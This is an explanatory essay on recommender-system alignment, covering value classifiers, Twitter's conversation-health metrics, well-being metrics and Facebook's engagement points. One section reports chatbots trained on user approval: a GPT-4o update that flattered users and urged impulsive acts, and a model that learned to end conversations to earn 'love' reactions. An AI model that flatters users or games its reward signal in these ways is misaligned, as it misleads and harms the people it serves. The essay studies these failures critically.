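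Most of the essay's case rested on the benefits for future AI. Vendrov and Nixon scored causes on a logarithmic scale from 80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on high-impact careers. They gave fixing recommenders for its own sake 20 to 23 points, compared with 20 for climate change. The contribution to reducing risks from advanced AI scored 23 to 26, close to the 27 that 80,000 Hours gave AI risk as a whole.

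They identified five problems common to both kinds of system:

- **Robustness.** Intelligence agencies and search-engine optimizers attack recommenders constantly, with far more resources than any internal test team has.
- **Language.** Speech and writing carry more information about what a person wants than clicks do, and nearly everyone can use them.
- **Scarce feedback.** Careful human judgements are expensive, so a system has to learn as much as possible from a few of them, together with plentiful data of lower quality.
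- **Communication.** A safe system should be able to explain its choices and ask people what they really prefer.
- **Human factors.** Researchers need to know how well people can supervise a machine, and recommenders have billions of users, many of whom might try an experimental interface.

Anyone working on recommenders would find out quickly whether an idea worked. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that solving recommender alignment would solve 1 to 10% of the alignment problem for advanced AI, though they could imagine the figure being as low as 0.1% or as high as 90%.

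Shah replied that someone who cares about advanced AI should work on it directly, and he denied that the two problems were very similar. He thought advanced AI was difficult because it acts deliberately and plans in situations nobody has seen before, which recommenders do not do. Vendrov called this "the real crux". He argued that a small but growing share of recommenders used reinforcement learning and could carry out complex new sequences of actions in pursuit of an objective. Shah asked how he knew. To Shah, most reinforcement learning systems seemed to repeat what had worked before, and only the very largest, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, might be exceptions.

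Vendrov and Nixon also considered how success with recommenders might make things worse. People who saw their feeds as empathetic and trustworthy might hand more decisions to AI in general. If the methods stopped working on more capable systems, this misplaced trust would have increased the danger. A company able to reduce the anger in a feed could also increase it, or bury criticism of itself. Finally, a partly aligned system might do damage that is harder to detect. A filter against anger, for example, would also suppress justified anger, such as the response to a genocide or to the failure to prepare for Hurricane Katrina. This last risk applies to almost any project that picks one value and turns it into a number.

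### Chatbots trained on approval

Chatbots have since provided a test of the claimed overlap, because developers train many of them partly on what users or paid raters like. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, probably weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting such behaviour. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial liked it. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too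 much on short-term feedback".

As with clickbait, the company rewarded a quick, low-effort reaction, then checked the result with a trial that relied on similar reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a stranger case, in which a chatbot was trained to earn "love" reactions. Users tended to give these as they ended a conversation, so the model learned to end conversations. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily optimized version, which repeatedly answered gibberish with "Bye!"

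Researchers disagree about how much of chatbots' flattery comes from training on approval. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which this training increases flattery if flattering answers are already overrepresented among those that earn high rewards. But Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training and found most of the flattery in place before training on preferences began. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

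Human raters also seem to have a fairly weak preference for agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human judgements. In the set with the largest gap, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and agreement was often appropriate. Personalization had a larger effect in the paper's tests. Across 14 models, putting a matching profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. The comparison with engagement therefore fits the GPT-4o episode well but is a poor general explanation of why chatbots flatter people.

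The overlap therefore looks real for one part of alignment, the choice of what to reward. It has little bearing on Shah's main point, because a model can learn to flatter people or say goodbye too often without planning anything. It also doesn't mean that recommenders were the best place to work. Denton and colleagues draw lessons from them for chatbots, but mostly as a warning, since the recommender problem remains unsolved. Vendrov and Nixon hoped that work on recommenders would teach AI to understand goals that people describe in their own words, but language models acquired much of that ability elsewhere. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) now applies those models to recommenders, so that people can type what they would like to see.

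## Turning a value into a classifier: the 2021 agenda

In the 2021 agenda, Stray and colleagues first looked at how companies had already changed their recommenders to serve values other than engagement. They found a common procedure, which they called "values engineering". People label examples of something the company wants more or less of, such as clickbait, and engineers use the labels to train a classifier, a model that estimates how likely an item is to belong to a category.

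The procedure has three steps. In identification, designers notice a bad outcome and find a concept that accounts for it. For instance, they might see that people keep opening videos with misleading titles and soon leave, and so define clickbait. In operationalization, they work out how to find instances of the concept. Staff can review items by hand, but a large platform usually needs a model, whose training data must be updated as new examples appear. The labels may come from paid workers or from users, who flag spam and answer surveys. In adjustment, designers change the system so that people see more or less content that fits the concept.

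### Training, launch and serving

Designers can make the adjustment at three points. *During training*, engineers give the ranking model an additional objective, so that it learns to limit clickbait as well as increase clicks. *At launch*, the team tracks how common clickbait is and favors changes that reduce it, even if the ranking formula has no term for clickbait. *During serving*, the system uses the classifier's output to add, remove or reorder items as it assembles a feed, sometimes after human review.

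Twitter made a change of this last kind in May 2018. Based on how some users behaved, it began showing their replies less in conversations and making their tweets less prominent in search (Fortune, 2018). The company hoped to act before anyone had to report a tweet. Outsiders rarely hear about launch decisions, but a team that tracks a concept at launch can catch side effects that no ranking penalty was designed for. If a new share button spreads more clickbait, for example, the team can find out while still testing the button.

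### A clickbait penalty at work

Suppose posts A and B have click probabilities of 0.30 and 0.15, so that A ranks first on clicks alone. A classifier gives A a 0.6 probability of being clickbait and B a probability of 0.1. The team subtracts 0.4 times this probability at serving:

$$\text{score} = \Pr(\text{click}) - 0.4\,\Pr(\text{clickbait})$$

| | Click probability | Clickbait probability | Score | Score if labellers are biased against B |
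|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Post B | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Post B now ranks first, as it would with any penalty weight above 0.3. A smaller weight would leave the order unchanged. Someone has to choose this weight, like the weights on clicks and comments, and more labels would not show what it should be.

The last column shows what happens if the labellers were biased. Suppose post B uses slang that its readers find ordinary but the labellers associate with cheap headlines. The classifier has learned this association and rates B at 0.3 instead of 0.1. B's score falls to 0.03 and A ranks first again, although neither post has changed. Any rating above 0.225 would have had the same effect. The team might never notice, because engineers usually test a classifier on labels they held back from training. If those labels came from the same people, the classifier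 will look accurate because it predicts their judgments correctly.

Labellers who are strict about everything do less damage to a ranking. If they pushed both ratings up by 0.2, the scores would drop to −0.02 and 0.03, and B would still lead by 0.05. But strictness matters a lot if the system removes every post whose rating exceeds a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.25, it would remove both posts.

### Clickbait, toxicity and misinformation

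By 2020 most large systems, including those of Facebook and the news app Flipboard, had moved from simple clickbait signals such as dwell time to classifiers trained on human labels. Stray and colleagues write that the classifiers worked better because they used more human feedback and a more flexible model, but they give no figures.

Hateful and harassing posts are harder to recognize because so much depends on context. Jigsaw, a Google unit, trained a "toxicity" model on labelled examples. Twitter tested it, and the *New York Times* used it to sort readers' comments before moderators looked at them. Stray and colleagues warn that such models can misread remarks in ways biased by race and gender. Members of minority groups sometimes call out racism by repeating the language used against them, and report that platforms then treat their posts as hate speech, according to research cited in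 *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025). Hanley and Durumeric (2025) have since released a toxicity detector that beats Jigsaw's on a standard set of online comments, but predicting labels more accurately does not correct any bias in them.

Even a careful human reader may not be able to identify misinformation from the text of a post. Verifying a video can require finding a witness and talking to them. Facebook therefore used its models for the more limited tasks of classifying web domains and users, and recognizing near-copies of items that somebody had already debunked. Professional fact-checkers and users who flagged false news judged what was true. This method can quickly apply a human verdict to thousands of copies, but a person must first judge each new falsehood.

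### Twitter's search for healthy conversation

Twitter also tried to measure something it wanted more of, healthy conversation. It modelled its approach on the work of Cortico, a non-profit. *Measuring The Health of Our Public Conversations*, by Cortico staff members Roy, Yi and Stevens (March 2018), set out four principles: shared attention (people talk about the same things), shared reality (they use the same facts), variety (they meet different opinions grounded in those facts) and receptivity (they listen to those opinions civilly). In its call for proposals, Twitter credited Cortico and asked outside experts for indicators more specific to its own service.

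More than 230 proposals arrived, and Twitter's *Measuring healthy conversation* announced two winners that July. A team led from Oxford planned to adapt classifiers for positive sentiment, cooperative emotion and complex reasoning, which earlier research had linked to lower prejudice between groups. The other team, led by the political scientist Rebekah Tromble, then at Leiden, settled on four measures. MilaNLP's *Twitter Healthy Conversations*, a project page from one of the participating research groups, defines them as follows:

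- **Mutual recognition:** how far people on opposing sides acknowledge and engage with each other's claims.
- **Diversity of perspectives:** the range of claims on the platform and how likely users are to encounter unfamiliar ones.
- **Incivility:** intensity that breaks norms, including profanity and vulgarity.
- **Intolerance:** attacks on people or groups, particularly over characteristics such as race, gender or religion.

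The distinction between incivility and intolerance shows why identification, the choice of which concept to measure, matters. Tromble said in Marketplace's *Twitter hires social scientists to help figure out our conversation problem* (2019) that swearing, and to some degree even name-calling, may help people's voices break through. Researchers at Civic Signals, a project on healthy online spaces, concluded that a flourishing space would not always be civil, according to Undark's *Researchers ask does enforcing civility stifle online debate* (2022). A company that chose incivility as its concept would therefore demote some valuable speech even with a perfect classifier. Diversity also has mixed effects. Tromble's team found that meeting opposing views can entrench some people in their own, which may encourage them to take part in politics but may also increase polarization.

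Tromble also explained that the team's measures would assess whole conversations and could not flag individual tweets. Twitter might have used them to decide where to look for problems, or to check whether a new feature made conversations worse, but it could not have used them as a term in its ranking score.

By March 2019 the Oxford team had left the project because it could not agree with Twitter on how to receive the data it needed, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Silicon Valley’s Stonewalling* (2019). In December a Twitter spokesman confirmed that Tromble's team had not received any data either. It is unclear whether Twitter ever used the team's measures.

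Stray and colleagues nevertheless wrote that someone had built a prototype of Cortico's four measures, with models trained on human labels. They cited Twitter's July 2018 announcement, which describes only plans. In May 2023 Cortico added a note to its original post saying that it had turned to alternatives to social media and "never worked on developing health metrics". The claim about a prototype therefore seems mistaken, although Twitter did test Jigsaw's toxicity model.

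Meanwhile, Twitter was trying changes to its interface. By 2021 it was asking people to read articles before retweeting them and to reconsider offensive tweets, according to *Can Twitter Get Us to Be Nice?*, published by IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University. Tromble, by then at that university, doubted that any large platform would become truly healthy while its business model rewarded outrageous posts. Twitter's use of "healthy" seems to have become narrower than Cortico's. *How User Experience Metrics complement "Content that Requires Enforcement"*, by psychoftech, quotes people who considered mean, angry or demeaning tweets bad for the world. Most such tweets break no rule, so Twitter would probably have counted them as healthy.

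### Do the criticisms follow from the cases?

Stray and colleagues accepted that values engineering had worked for a variety of problems but did not think it was good enough as a general method. They called it reactive because companies dealt with problems one at a time, often only after those problems had spread widely. This description fits clickbait, toxicity and misinformation, but not some of the agenda's other cases, such as Spotify's efforts to help lesser-known artists. Reacting is also less of a fault than it sounds, since a company could hardly have defined clickbait before it existed.

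They also argued that solving one problem can create another that is harder to measure. Their example, a company switching from one engagement measure (clicks) to another (time spent), shows a real risk but involves no classifier. The toxicity case supports the point better. A model that misclassifies some groups' speech as toxic may protect other people from abuse while shrinking those groups' audience, and the company is less likely to have a metric for lost audiences than for insults.

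Their objection about scale is that each concept requires user research, new metrics, labelled data and training, which take months if not years, while recommenders serve billions of people in millions of communities. A single clickbait classifier can serve a billion people reasonably well if nearly all of them dislike clickbait. Concepts such as hate speech are harder because communities disagree about them, so a company might need separate definitions and labels for each community. The agenda gives no timetable for any of its cases. Twitter's project still had no data after 17 months, but the delay was due to problems with data access rather than labelling.

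The most serious criticism is that designers first solve the problems they can see, which favours their own moral views and the issues that affect them and their social circles. This is plausible, but the cases hardly test it, because they begin after a company has chosen a problem and so cannot show what it overlooked. Clickbait, harassment and false news were also obvious to almost everyone. Twitter's project offers some support for the criticism, since the company asked experts around the world how to define healthy conversation, then had a committee from its own departments review the answers.

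### Four proposed directions

One of the agenda's alternatives was to develop useful measures of alignment. No single definition of value suits every recommender, but many values are widely shared, and policymakers and economists already measure some of them. Measures of well-being, for example, combine people's reports of their feelings and activities with statistics such as the unemployment rate. Stray and colleagues wanted standard tests for each kind of recommender, so that researchers could tell whether one recommender was better aligned than another.

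They also called for users and other stakeholders to help design a system, have more control over its routine operation and get good ways to raise new problems. Designers would then no longer have to notice every problem themselves, but someone would still have to identify the stakeholders and work out how to resolve their competing demands.

Interactive value learning would replace fixed sets of labels with an ongoing exchange between people and the system. The recommenders with the most troubling effects often have passive interfaces, such as endless feeds and autoplay, that let users express very little. Stray and colleagues hoped techniques from alignment research, such as inverse reward design, could infer what people intend and give them more precise and predictable control.

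The remaining proposal was to design around considered judgement, meaning what people think once they have information and time to reflect. Many people report watching more television than they approve of afterwards, so their viewing is a poor guide to what they would endorse.

All of this takes up little more than a page, and it is a research programme more than a design.

### Language models as labellers

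In 2021, building a classifier for a new concept usually required labelled data for that concept. A large language model can label posts from a written definition, which makes it possible to build dozens of value classifiers at once. For *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) collected 145 values from six published frameworks, including the list in the 2022 synthesis, and built 78 classifiers from them. For each classifier, they removed references to particular platforms from the published definition and put the rest into a prompt. Their browser extension takes five to ten seconds to re-rank a person's X feed by the values that person has turned up or down. On a sample of 12 values, the model's judgement of whether a value was present matched human raters' average judgement 81.2% of the time.

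Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic values, which include caring, tradition and achievement. GPT-4o scored each post from 0 to 6 on every value. The ranking score is again a weighted sum, now with 19 terms, each with a weight between −1 and 1. In one experiment, 141 people saw two versions of their own X feed, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. They identified the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. In another, 250 people set the weights themselves. Those who changed one weight recognized their feed 72.6% of the time, and those who changed several did so 61.5% of the time. The classifiers' scores evidently reflect something people can see, but it is harder to see when several values are combined.

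The labels' accuracy depends on whose judgement they are compared with. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 people rate 5,211 posts on the same 19 values. Raters agreed little with one another, and an off-the-shelf language model's ratings matched theirs even less. For example, everyone thought a post about invisible disabilities expressed concern for equality, but they were divided on whether it expressed humility. Yet Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, using most of the same posts, found that the model's ratings were slightly closer to the average rating than a typical human rater's were, with an error of 0.95 points against 1.07.

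Both findings can be true. If half the raters give a post 0 for humility and half give it 6, a model that predicts 3 matches the average exactly but is 3 points off for every rater. People also disagree about the values expressed in text outside social media. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two people read each of 1,000 Russian texts and chose its main value from a list of ten. They agreed on 62.4% of the texts.

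Epstein and colleagues address this by having each user label a few well-chosen posts and adapting the model to that person. Its predictions then agree with the user's judgements better than other people's ratings do. This requires some of the labelling that language models were supposed to save.

Language models have thus removed much of the difficulty of turning values into classifiers. They also weaken the objection about scale, because one set of classifiers can serve people who want very different feeds. People still have to check the labels, and Kolluri and colleagues did this for only 12 of their 78 values. They also dropped values that nobody can identify in a single post, such as diversity of content. They kept factual accuracy, but their classifier receives only the post with its images and link details, so it can be used to assess little more than whether a claim looks accurate.

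The process of identifying values has changed less. Users of these tools choose the weights, but researchers chose which values to include, and Kolluri and colleagues leave open who should govern a larger library of values. Few people adjust controls, so the company's default weights would probably determine most feeds on a real platform. The labeller's bias also remains a problem. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues warn that their model may overrepresent values that Western cultures prioritize, and that this is hard to detect without objectively correct labels for comparison.

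Goodhart's law applies to these classifiers too. Both tools re-ranked posts written for X's existing algorithm, so the experiments cannot show how well the classifiers would work once people began writing posts to score well on them.

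## Well-being as an objective

Although a model can often recognize clickbait from the headline, nobody can tell from a post whether its reader is living well. A company that wants its recommender to improve people's well-being has to study those people as well as the posts, then find something in the feed that it can change. Facebook and YouTube both described attempts at something like this before the joint projects began. Jonathan Stray turned their experience into a general method in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (2020).

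### What well-being means

*Subjective well-being* is how people experience and judge their own lives. In the psychologist Ed Diener's account, it consists of life satisfaction, positive emotions and the absence of negative ones. Other psychologists think a good life takes more than feeling good. Carol Ryff's model, for example, includes autonomy, purpose and personal growth. *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* (van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert, 2023) uses the standard labels "hedonic" for Diener's approach and "eudaimonic" for Ryff's.

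*Objective well-being* consists of circumstances that an outsider can check, such as health, income and employment. Governments long relied on statistics about these alone, but someone with a good salary can still be miserable, so many governments now collect data on subjective well-being too.

*Community well-being* is how well a group is doing, whether its members share a town, a profession or an online forum. Adding up individual scores doesn't fully measure it. For example, a feed could keep every resident of a town entertained while the local paper lost its readers and nobody followed the council's work. An average can also hide harm to one part of the group.

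Pleasure is narrower than any of these because it may last only as long as the video. Satisfaction, as platforms use the word, is a judgement about a product or a single recommendation. A viewer might give five stars to every video watched after midnight and still be worse off from losing sleep. Economists have found lower well-being among people who struggle to control how much television they watch.

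### Instruments

The best-known measure is the question "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", answered on a scale from 0 to 10. Stray writes in its favour that the answers correlate with how people make major decisions, are similarly reliable across cultures, and carry enough information for governments to compare policies. He had also written, in an earlier post for Partnership on AI, that passing moods do not affect the answers much. That is useful to a government, but it makes it harder for a team to tell whether last month's change to a feed did any good.

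The Better Life Index of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, puts this question alongside statistics from ten other areas of life. These statistics include rooms per person, long-term unemployment, air pollution, the homicide rate, time for leisure and whether people feel safe walking alone at night. A ranking algorithm can do little to change most of them. One exception is voter turnout, also in the index, which a large experiment on Facebook raised with messages to users.

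The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which sets many technical standards, gathered measures like these for people who build AI. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020) describe the collection, which they helped to write, in *IEEE 7010*. The collection defines well-being to include the flourishing of individuals and communities and a thriving natural environment. Its indicators cover twelve domains, including emotions, mental health, work, culture and government. The 2022 synthesis drew on it for its list of values.

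IEEE 7010 also sets out a procedure. A company first works out which people its system might affect and interviews some of them, then picks indicators that fit the likely effects. It collects data before people start using the system and again afterwards, both from those affected and from statistically similar people who are not. It uses the results to improve the system, then repeats the process.

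The comparison group is there because well-being changes for many reasons. Suppose users' average life satisfaction falls from 6.8 to 6.7 over a year, while that of similar non-users falls from 6.9 to 6.6. The estimated effect of the system is the difference between the two changes:

$$(6.7-6.8)-(6.6-6.9) = -0.1+0.3 = +0.2$$

Users became less satisfied, perhaps because it was a bad year for everyone, but the system seems to have helped. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if users and non-users would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful when people choose whether to join a platform. A company can estimate the effect of the whole product by using a baseline from before people join, while a baseline from just before an algorithm change, as Stray suggests, comes closer to measuring the effect of ranking.

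Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that tracing a change in well-being to one product is difficult, and in 2020 they had no case studies to report. Stray also found no published examples of the comparison. A platform can trace such changes better by randomly assigning different feeds to its users.

### Stray's proposal

Stray treats the managers and the algorithm as one optimizing system, since engineers work towards the numbers on which the company judges them. His method has these steps:

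1. Identify the community the company means to benefit, and involve it.
2. Choose a well-being metric, perhaps from an existing collection. The community's involvement may matter most here.
3. Judge the team that builds and runs the system by this metric.
4. Write the metric into the algorithm's objective, or use it to assess other changes to the design.
5. Find out what actually happened to people, and adjust the system or the metric.

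The company should be open about all of this, so that the community can take part and hold it to account.

Judging managers by a well-being metric gives them more options than changing the ranking formula does. If a chronological feed turned out to be better for people, a team with a well-being target would have a reason to switch to one, but a ranking algorithm couldn't make that switch itself. Stray doesn't think more user control would make the metric unnecessary, even if everyone used the controls, because choices that are good for each person can still add up to a bad result for the group.

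The later paper's list omits one step from his April 2020 post. In the post, a company that had chosen a well-being metric would next define a proxy for it. The company had to be able to collect the proxy for only the people the system affects and estimate it for feeds that nobody had yet seen. The paper discusses the problem of finding a proxy elsewhere, but it deserved its own step because a life satisfaction survey gives only one number per person, and a ranking system needs a score for every candidate post.

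Stray anticipated that people could game a metric, that short-term gains could hide long-term losses, and that measured polarization might fall only because a minority had gone silent. His main safeguard is again that people can change the objective, which depends on the company noticing the problem and being willing to act.

At Delft University of Technology, van der Maden and colleagues carried out part of such a process during the COVID-19 pandemic. Students, staff and mental health professionals helped design a questionnaire about well-being on campus, and the university used the answers to decide how to help. In an experiment with 1,719 people, the questionnaire was more predictive than existing ones, and people preferred filling it in. The results do not show that the whole system made anyone better off. A university also has an obvious community to consult, unlike a platform with billions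 of users.

### YouTube: from watch time to satisfaction

YouTube's case shows how strongly a team's metric can shape a product. In 2011 Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive, urged the company to maximize watch time instead of the number of views. He assumed that people were happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute one. The company later set a target of a billion hours a day. Its engineers looked for changes that might add as little as 0.2% to watch time, and found around 150 in 2016 alone. If each had added 0.2%, together they would have raised watch time by about 35%.

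YouTube made some exceptions, including the clickbait penalty. It stopped recommending tabloid-style videos such as "World's Worst Parents", whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on the stove. After three weeks watch time was down half a percent, but by three months it had more than recovered. Goodrow's explanation was that people had found more satisfying things to watch. His account, which Stray takes from Doerr's book, doesn't make clear what he was comparing. Half a percent is only two or three of those 0.2% improvements, so the loss was small even before watch time recovered.

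YouTube began adding measures of user satisfaction in 2015. Google later explained that people who watched for longer did not always have a positive experience, so YouTube started asking viewers whether they were satisfied with particular recommendations. A 2019 paper by YouTube engineers described a ranking system with two groups of objectives, engagement and satisfaction. Its examples of satisfaction were liking a video and rating a recommendation, although liking a video is also something people do in normal use.

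Stray assumed in his paper that satisfaction was similar to well-being, though he noted that YouTube had never said so. This assumption is generous, because asking about one recommendation cannot show whether someone watches too many good videos, although the surveys probably do identify videos that people regret immediately.

### Facebook: meaningful social interactions

Facebook did use the word "well-being". In December 2017 two of its researchers, Ginsberg and Burke, published a review of the evidence on the company's blog. They concluded that passively scrolling through other people's posts may make users feel worse, while interacting with people they care about can be good for them. The following month Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that he was changing the goal for product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "meaningful social interactions".

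Stray reconstructed how Facebook's system worked from public statements. Facebook asked a panel of thousands of people about the most meaningful content they had seen. Zuckerberg told investors that the company would count the interactions people reported as meaningful. Engineers trained a model to predict whether a post would lead to such an interaction, and the News Feed algorithm ranked posts partly on that prediction. In Stray's diagram, the effects on well-being are unobserved because they happen outside Facebook.

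On the same call, Zuckerberg said that changes to video recommendations and other quality changes had reduced time on Facebook by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day. (This implies a total of a billion hours a day, the figure Vendrov and Nixon used.) Stray took this as evidence that large companies will accept less engagement for social ends. But the reduction came in the last quarter of 2017, before Zuckerberg announced the new goal for the News Feed, so it does not measure that goal's effect. Stray found no company statement of how the goal affected well-being.

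### The internal documents of 2021

More evidence came out in September 2021, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal Facebook documents. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) wrote that the company measured its success with points. A like was worth one point. A reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation was worth five, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

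Two invented posts show the effect, before any multipliers:

| | Likes | Significant comments | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo from a friend's holiday | 100 | 2 | 160 |
| Post that starts an argument | 20 | 10 | 320 |

The argument gets twice as many points with a fifth of the likes. As Hagey and Horwitz describe the points, they do not depend on whether the comments are kind. Facebook's surveys may have helped to set the point values, but the public accounts do not explain how the surveys relate to the values.

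The documents also revealed that Facebook introduced the new metric partly to reverse a decline in engagement. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, people were posting less about their own lives, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. In tests in August 2018, time on the platform fell as expected, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. According to an internal note of November 2019, reported by KVIA, the metric had quickly helped with the engagement problem. Facebook had thus accepted less time on the platform in return for more activity and more daily users, which weakens Stray's inference about social ends.

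The change was good for users in some ways. Posts from close connections were more trustworthy than those from distant acquaintances, and people found them more meaningful. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many felt that their feeds had become worse. Researchers at the company found that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage and sensationalism, and that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

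Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018. Political parties may also have liked being able to blame an algorithm for their attacks on opponents. Still, Hagey and Horwitz cite similar complaints from Spain, Taiwan and India, and Facebook's data scientists took the complaints seriously enough to propose fixes.

One repair weakened the part of the formula that favoured posts likely to attract comments and shares as they passed down a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that this reduced false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook made the change for civic and health information. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then met Zuckerberg and proposed extending it. In her note of the meeting, she wrote that he was open to testing this but that the company would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with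 MSI impact". MSI, or meaningful social interactions, was the metric meant to protect users, and Facebook was now treating a possible drop in it as a reason not to fix the harm it was causing.

Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. This is true, but Facebook's staff had made a much narrower accusation, that the formula rewarded divisive posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, gave a better reply when he said that people will exploit any optimization in some way and that the company had a team to find and limit the damage. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political content.

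### Where the chain broke

Facebook's stated aim was well-being, but in designing its feed it replaced that aim first with active use, then with meaningful interaction, and finally with points for comments and shares.

The research behind the move from well-being to active use was tentative. The academic review that Ginsberg and Burke cited offered an explanation for why active use sometimes predicts well-being, but did not claim that it always does. Still, the move seems reasonable for people who care about each other, and the finding about close connections is consistent with it.

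Bigger problems came when Facebook assigned points to interactions. Commenting on a friend's photo and insulting a stranger are both active use, and an insult between strangers could still earn points. The panel surveys could have distinguished the two if Facebook had measured success by survey answers instead of interaction counts. Publishers and political parties then learned which kinds of posts were distributed widely and produced more of them, as Goodhart's law would predict.

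Neither problem had to be permanent. Staff noticed within months, and Stray's safeguard was in place, since people could change the objective. But as far as the public record shows, the company had no regular measure of well-being itself that could take priority over the points. Without one, staff could see that a proposed repair would reduce interactions, but could not see its benefits as clearly.

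The documents contain evidence about anger, falsehoods and the quality of feeds, which are related to well-being but distinct from it, so they do not show that the change made users unhappier. Facebook's original claim that the change would be good for people is just as untested.

### Experiments on feeds and well-being

To find out how ranking affects well-being, researchers have to vary the ranking while people use the platform. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) did this for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election, using a browser extension that changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The 9,386 participants got either the platforms' own ranking or one of five alternatives, most designed to reduce political hostility. Some alternatives reordered posts to favour compassion and reasoning, and others added news or replaced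 political posts.

The participants also completed the WHO-5, a World Health Organization questionnaire in which people rate how often five statements, such as "I have felt calm and relaxed", were true over the past two weeks. Across the five alternatives, well-being changed by −0.003 standard deviations, which is practically zero. The standard error of 0.019 gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.04 to +0.03, so a large average effect is unlikely. None of the five alternatives had a significant effect on its own.

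People's reports of their time on the platforms got worse, falling by 0.038 standard deviations on an index of four questions: whether they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a bad experience or seen something bad for the world. Most of the fall came from the feed with added news and the one with posts that challenged political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues do not know why, but suggest that news can be upsetting and that the new posts may have displaced ones people valued. The four questions might have led a company to withdraw these two feeds, even though the WHO-5 showed no harm.

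The null result has limits. None of the feeds was designed to raise well-being, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey. Participants also had little exposure to the altered feeds. The extension worked only on computers, where they spent an average of about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms combined, and they saw the usual feeds on their phones. So few minutes were unlikely to change how rested or cheerful people felt.

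Experiments that isolate ranking have found that it affects how users feel in the moment. In the audit by Milli and colleagues, described earlier, the posts that Twitter's algorithm amplified made users feel worse. This is compatible with the WHO-5 result, since a few irritating posts can briefly worsen someone's mood without changing how they feel over the two weeks that the WHO-5 covers.

Evidence on social media as a whole is more worrying but harder to interpret. Presenting that year's *World Happiness Report*, the Wellbeing Research Centre (2026) at Oxford reported that life evaluations among under-25s in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have fallen by almost one point out of ten in a decade, and that heavy social media use appears to be contributing. According to heise online's summary of the findings, *World Happiness Report 2026*, algorithmic feeds full of images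 and influencers correlate most strongly with envy, stress and depression, while messaging services have a weaker link.

The contrast between feeds and messaging is consistent with ranking doing harm, but it is only an association. Unhappy teenagers may scroll more, and those who mostly message friends may have more friends to begin with. In some regions, young people who use no social media also report lower satisfaction, which is inconsistent with the idea that less use is always better.

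Allcott and colleagues' experiment gives cleaner evidence because it compared people who left Facebook for four weeks with people who stayed. Those who left gained slightly in well-being and spent more time with others offline. But leaving removes the algorithm and also friends' posts, advertisements, notifications and the habit of checking. In the 2022 synthesis, Stray and colleagues note that most studies of social media cannot separate these influences. They add that broadcast television can also be addictive, even though it shows everyone the same programmes. The gain from quitting may therefore come mainly from the time it frees, in which case a better-ordered feed would not produce it.

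For companies, the difficulty of detecting small effects is less of an obstacle than it is for academics. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two randomly assigned groups, a simple comparison needs about this many people in each:

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

Detecting an effect of 0.01 standard deviations requires about 157,000 people per group. Most universities could not run a survey this large, but a platform with a billion users could run one before a major launch, provided that the respondents in each group were still comparable. An effect that small would be worth knowing about if it reached all billion users. A well-being questionnaire is therefore a realistic way to check a new ranking system after months of use. It cannot be used to rank individual posts, because a person's answer about the past two weeks cannot be attributed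 to any one post.

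## What users value: behaviour, surveys and considered judgement

A streaming service has to estimate how much a user values each programme to decide which to put first, and the evidence often conflicts. Suppose Dana watches a reality show most evenings. In a survey, she asks for more documentaries, and she watches a few when the service suggests them. At the end of the month she looks back and regrets both, because the show kept her up too late and she watched the documentaries out of duty and remembers little of them.

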